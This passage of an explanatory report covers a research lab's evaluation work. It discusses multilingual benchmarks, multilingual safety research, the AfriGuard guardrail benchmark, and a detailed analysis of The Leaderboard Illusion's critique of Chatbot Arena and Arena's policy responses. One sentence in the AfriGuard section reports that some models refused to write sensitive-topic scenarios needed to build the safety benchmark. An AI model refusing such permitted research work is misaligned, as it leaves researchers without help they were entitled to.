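| Google | Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Global MMLU Lite |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | MMMLU, Global PIQA |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | MMMLU |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | MMMLU |
| Meta | Llama 4 | MGSM (school mathematics) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | INCLUDE, MMMLU, MGSM |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | Global MMLU, INCLUDE |

Google's use of Global MMLU Lite is the best evidence of influence, because Google had its own researchers and didn't need the lab's help. Alibaba's use of INCLUDE is nearly as strong. Apertus, a public Swiss project, is weaker evidence because the Swiss AI Initiative had helped build INCLUDE. OpenAI and Anthropic used OpenAI's test. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the table, so it is evidence of early uptake rather than of what developers report now.

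Within the year, Google switched from Global MMLU Lite to other tests. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reported MMMLU and Global PIQA, a test of everyday common sense in many languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 89% on Global MMLU Lite, which left little room to tell good models apart. That can't be the whole explanation for the switch, because MMMLU is no harder than Global MMLU.

Reporting results on culturally sensitive questions separately has spread much less than the dataset itself. Google, for example, gave one combined score for Global MMLU Lite. Half of that score comes from culturally sensitive questions, so culture counts for more than in ordinary MMLU, but readers can't see whether a model did badly on them. Translating English tasks also remains the standard approach, according to *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), which argues that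 such tests miss how well a model writes in other languages.

The lab's latest test is meant to be harder to saturate. For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,191 riddles from 167 volunteers in 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. In one German riddle, a model has to name "the German 9/11". This requires reading the date in the German order, as 9 November, and giving the German name for that day, *Schicksalstag* (day of fate). The riddles are not multiple choice, and native speakers judged 68,067 different answers.

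The best model solved 79.4% of the riddles overall, but no model solved more than 22% of those in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, or Mongondow, a language of Indonesia. Translating the riddles into English for five of the communities with the hardest riddles closed only about a fifth of the gap with high-resource communities. This suggests the models lack local knowledge as well as knowledge of the language, although translation can also lose clues. Most communities had only one or two writers, so a low score may partly reflect one writer's preference for obscure riddles.

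### Safety in other languages

Safety research has the same bias towards English. In 2025 the lab and outside colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety from five years of conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly body. Even Mandarin, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English. In the latest year reviewed, 118 papers dealt only with English and 35 dealt with other languages.

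The review concludes that the imbalance has grown. The imbalance is real, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker than the review implies. The gap in the number of papers widened, but the share of papers covering other languages rose from about 14% (one of seven) at the start of the period to 23% at the end, with some ups and downs. The review also found its papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety", so it may have missed work on hate speech and similar subjects, which researchers have studied in many languages.

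In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin and 15 co-authors (2025) ask policymakers to support multilingual datasets, research, and transparency about the languages a model serves. Other researchers cite both this policy paper and the review in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026), which argues that safety measures reach other languages late and are less thorough there.

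*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) tests this in ten African languages. It includes two harmless and two harmful requests for each of its scenarios, which are set in particular African countries. Because all four requests share a setting, a model can't pass by treating every mention of, say, ethnic tension as dangerous. Nearly half of the guardrail models, which developers use to filter harmful requests, scored 53.1 or less out of 100 at telling the two kinds apart, while guessing would score about 50.

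The study also found that chatbots often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were too garbled to be useful. A simple count of harmful answers would make such a chatbot look safe. This protection could disappear as the chatbot gets better at the language, unless its safety training improves too.

AfriGuard doesn't entirely follow the lab's own advice. Grok 3, xAI's model, generated the scenarios and requests in English, partly because other models refused to write about sensitive topics. Google Translate then put them into the African languages. Native speakers checked each stage, which improves on raw translation, but the requests may still not sound like something a Hausa speaker would type. The lab's part was also small, since only one of the 23 authors, Julia Kreutzer, belongs to it. Many of the others come from Masakhane, a network of researchers on African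 languages.

Companies and governments now accept the general point. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on testing for help with weapons and cyberattacks, notes that most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages. It also cites the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, which call for tests in under-represented languages and cultures. Both documents are consistent with the lab's position, but many other researchers had been making the same argument, so this is not evidence that the lab persuaded anyone. A government evaluator using one of the lab's datasets to test a model would be better evidence, but there is no clear public example yet.

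## The study of Chatbot Arena and what it changed

The lab's best-known work on testing is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025), which argued that Chatbot Arena's rules gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. University researchers launched Chatbot Arena, now simply Arena, in May 2023. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Since users can ask whatever they like, a developer can't just memorise the test. Companies and investors came to treat a high place on the leaderboard as a sign of quality.

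### How votes become scores

A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that met strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate players in sports and games. Each model $i$ has a strength $\beta_i$, and its chance of beating model $j$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}$$

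Arena finds the model strengths $\beta_i$ that make the recorded votes most likely, then converts each into an Arena score, $1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\beta_i$. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. Two models' scores can be compared even if the models have never faced each other, as long as shared opponents connect them.

Each score is an estimate, and chance affects it more when votes are few. For evenly matched models, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

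Arena also lets companies test unreleased models, or private variants, under made-up names. Suppose a company enters ten identical models, each with a true score of 1200, and each collects 1,000 votes. Their measured scores will scatter around 1200 with a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of ten such scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value, which is 1200 + 1.54 × 11, or about 1217. If the company publishes only that score, it gains an average of 17 points over a competitor that enters one equally good model.

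Real variants differ in quality, so the winner is probably both better and luckier than the rest. In an example from the paper's appendix, 50 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues estimate the gain from choosing the best at 56 points, using an approximation that runs high. A direct calculation gives about 47, of which only about 4 come from luck. They call the whole gain bias, but most of it is a real difference in how much users like the model. The stronger complaint is about fairness. Even if every published score is accurate, a company that tests 27 versions on Arena's users has an advantage over one that tests a single version, because it can find the version those users like best.

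### What the study found

The study covers 243 models from 42 providers and draws on about 2 million comparisons, which Arena calls battles. Arena's public records leave out private tests, so the team looked for them with a script that sampled about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

Shortly before Meta released Llama 4, 27 models on the main leaderboard named Meta or Llama as their origin in their replies. Google had ten private variants and Amazon seven, while academic labs had none. Another 16 Meta models appeared on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Relying on replies can misidentify a model's developer, because a model that another company built on Llama may also name Llama. For seven of the 27, the team also had no more than four replies each. But Arena did not dispute the count when it replied to the paper.

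Testing also gives providers data, since a provider that runs its own model sees every prompt users send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models, which have more permissive licences, received 8.9%.

The paper's comparison of how often models appeared is less convincing. One Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles on their busiest days, while no model from the Allen Institute for AI got much above 3%. These figures are maximums, and OpenAI's comes from a day with only 100 sampled battles. Google and OpenAI also had several times as many models, which gave them more chances of a high maximum, the same flaw that the paper criticises in Arena's scores.

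The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. It describes all 205 as "silently deprecated", but its percentages for closed, open-weight and open-source models add up to 205 only if they include models that Arena had openly retired. Without those, the number is about 167, still more than three times the number Arena listed as retired.

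After Arena retires a model, the model keeps a score based on older prompts. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, so a multilingual model retired early would have missed many of the prompts that suited it best. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one of them halfway through changed the final ranking. The team chose win rates that reversed sharply from one kind of task to another, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how serious it is on Arena.

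### Two experiments

In March 2025 the team tested multiple submissions on Arena itself, using Aya Vision, the lab's text-and-image model. It entered two copies of the 8-billion-parameter version, without telling Arena they were identical, and two different variants of the 32-billion-parameter version. In the table, the figures after ± are the distances to the two ends of each error range.

| Pair | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked between them |
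|---|---|---|---|
| Identical 8B copies | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Different 32B variants | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

The 17-point gap between identical copies is unremarkable, since with errors of this size two copies of one model will differ by about 12 points on average. It shows how little four places on the leaderboard can mean, but it doesn't reveal a fault in Arena's arithmetic.

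The error ranges of the 32B variants also overlap, but some of the 38-point gap between their scores is probably real, because chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 34 points only one time in twenty. However, the paper describes these scores as the "extreme ends" of what the two models obtained, so luck is more likely to have contributed.

The other experiment tested whether Arena data helps a developer do well on Arena. The team trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures in which none, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with the 30% mixture and 49.9% with the 70% mixture, a relative gain of 112% overall. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed little, at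 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the 112% gain isn't evidence of how the model would do on Arena itself. This is too dismissive, since ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with Arena's, but the gain might well have been smaller with human voters than with GPT-4o as the judge. The evidence is thinner for Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the gain was specific to Arena. The model's MMLU score was flat, but MMLU doesn't measure conversation, so it can't show whether the model had become a better chatbot in general or only better at Arena's prompts. A writing test with prompts from another source would have been more informative.

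A simpler reason to think that recent data helps is that Arena's users repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### Arena's reply and the authors' answer

The main dispute was over how much private testing raised scores. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It rejected the paper's claim of 100 points or more because that figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen how widely the variants' scores would spread.

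The revised paper responds to Arena's criticism, but its figures are inconsistent. A summary box still gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20, even though testing more variants should produce a larger gain. The 100-point figure is probably left over from the first version, since it matches the claim Arena criticized. The appendix supports the 50-point figure and also calculates a gain of 17.7 points from testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. That calculation again uses the approximation that overestimates the gain, and a direct calculation gives about 14 points.

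So the two sides nearly agree about the effect of luck. The figure of 50 depends on how much real variants differ, and the paper's only live evidence on that comes from one pair of 32B models. Nobody outside Meta knows how much its 27 variants differed.

Arena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not 8.8%. It correctly pointed out that the paper's figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The revised paper reports open-weight and open-source models separately, and their shares add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Closed models still account for about 60% of the activity by either count.

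Arena also complained that "The Leaderboard Illusion" left out the error ranges for the Aya Vision test, although Arena had provided them. The revised paper includes them.

The remaining argument was about access to testing. Arena said that any provider could test as many variants as Arena's system could handle, and that it had published its rules in March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The paper counts six private Cohere models, including two on the image leaderboard, and says that Cohere had run no private tests before this study. Arena's comparison also leaves out Meta, for which the paper counts 43. In the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that providers may test several variants, which suggests that its earlier rules had not made this clear and that some providers may not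 have known they could.

### Later estimates of hidden selection

Independent work supports a modest estimate of the luck involved. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) resampled 4,676 Arena battles and found that a company would gain 45 points by publishing the best of 27 entries. But the models in that sample had a median of only 163 battles each. Messing projects a gain of 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median for a model when it joins the live leaderboard. Messing formerly worked at Meta and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind, but the projection agrees well with the other estimates.

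| Estimate | Variants | Votes per model | Gain from luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example above | 10 | 1,000 | 17 |
| Arena | 50 | 3,000 | 11 |
| Singh and colleagues, identical models | 50 | 3,000 | 17.7 |
| Messing, sample | 27 | 163 | 45 |
| Messing, projection | 27 | 3,464 | 10 |

Ten points can still matter because the leading models are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top model beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time. That is a gap of about 56 points, or an average of about three points per place, so ten points gained by luck could move a model up about three places.

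Hays and colleagues studied a related tactic, in which a company openly enters copies of a model and benefits from whichever ranks highest. They proved that this can help the company even when voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, a single extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. They propose that each company rank its own models before it sees the votes, and that no model be allowed to score higher than one its maker ranked above it.

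They describe an easier solution for private tests, which is to calculate the public score only from votes cast after release. The lucky votes that helped a variant win its private test then don't affect its rank.

A company also gains less from luck when its variants are similar, because near-identical models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants might offer only as many chances at a lucky score as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed benchmarks instead of votes, they found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming no hidden testing. Private variants are therefore only part of the problem with leaderboards, since many readers also take seriously differences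 that are too small to be meaningful.

### Cohere's stake in the dispute

Cohere competes on Arena, and the study began after the team noticed that Aya Expanse was appearing less often than closed models. Eight of the 13 authors worked at the lab or elsewhere in Cohere. The other five came from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and the universities of Waterloo and Washington. They make the paper more credible, but one of them also worked at the Allen Institute, which had its own models on the leaderboard and fares poorly in the study's comparisons.

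The paper discloses most of this. It names the models Cohere had entered, explains how the study began and identifies Cohere's private variants. Four of those variants were text models from Cohere's Command family, and the study reports that running more variants brought in more prompts. But it doesn't give the text models' scores, even though its first recommendation is that Arena should publish every such score.

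However, Arena itself supports the central facts. It confirms that companies may test several private variants, and by its own figures, closed models get most of the battles. The simulated gains and the training experiment need more caution, because the gains depend on an assumed spread and the experiment used a private Cohere dataset that outsiders can't inspect.

### What Arena changed

Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, clearly adopts one of the paper's five recommendations and adopts another in part.

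| Recommendation | In Arena's policy? |
|---|---|
| Publish all scores, including those of private variants, and allow no withdrawals | No. Arena gives private results only to the provider, which may withdraw a model during testing. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No. Providers may test several, as far as Arena's system allows. |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | No. Arena may retire a model when, for example, a newer one in the same series exists or several providers offer cheaper and better ones. |
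| Choose the pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | In part. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments. |
| List every model that Arena removes | Yes. A public list covers all models retired from battles. |

Arena also made a change that the paper had not asked for. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 the leaderboard has marked the score of any model that was tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it receives enough new votes after release. Arena's original promise covered only cases with more than ten variants in parallel. The new rule is broader but vaguer, because it omits the promised threshold of 2,000 new votes.

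The mark reduces the effect of luck but may not remove it, because the policy doesn't say that Arena discards the earlier votes. If Arena keeps them, a lucky lead of 17 points from 1,000 private votes would shrink to about 6 after 2,000 new ones. The mark doesn't address unequal opportunities to test. A company can still try many versions, withhold the weaker results and receive users' conversations to improve its models.

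The study probably deserves some credit for the preliminary marks and the list of retired models, because Arena promised both in its reply. Other changes are harder to attribute to the study. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to pairings that occur very often, but in its changelog it described this as a correction for unequal numbers of votes and didn't mention the paper.

Arena was also under pressure before the study appeared. Earlier in April 2025, Meta drew criticism for promoting the leaderboard score of a Llama 4 version that differed from the one it released. Arena's policy now requires providers that show a model on the leaderboard before release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. That rule addresses the Llama 4 complaint more directly than it addresses any of the paper's five recommendations.
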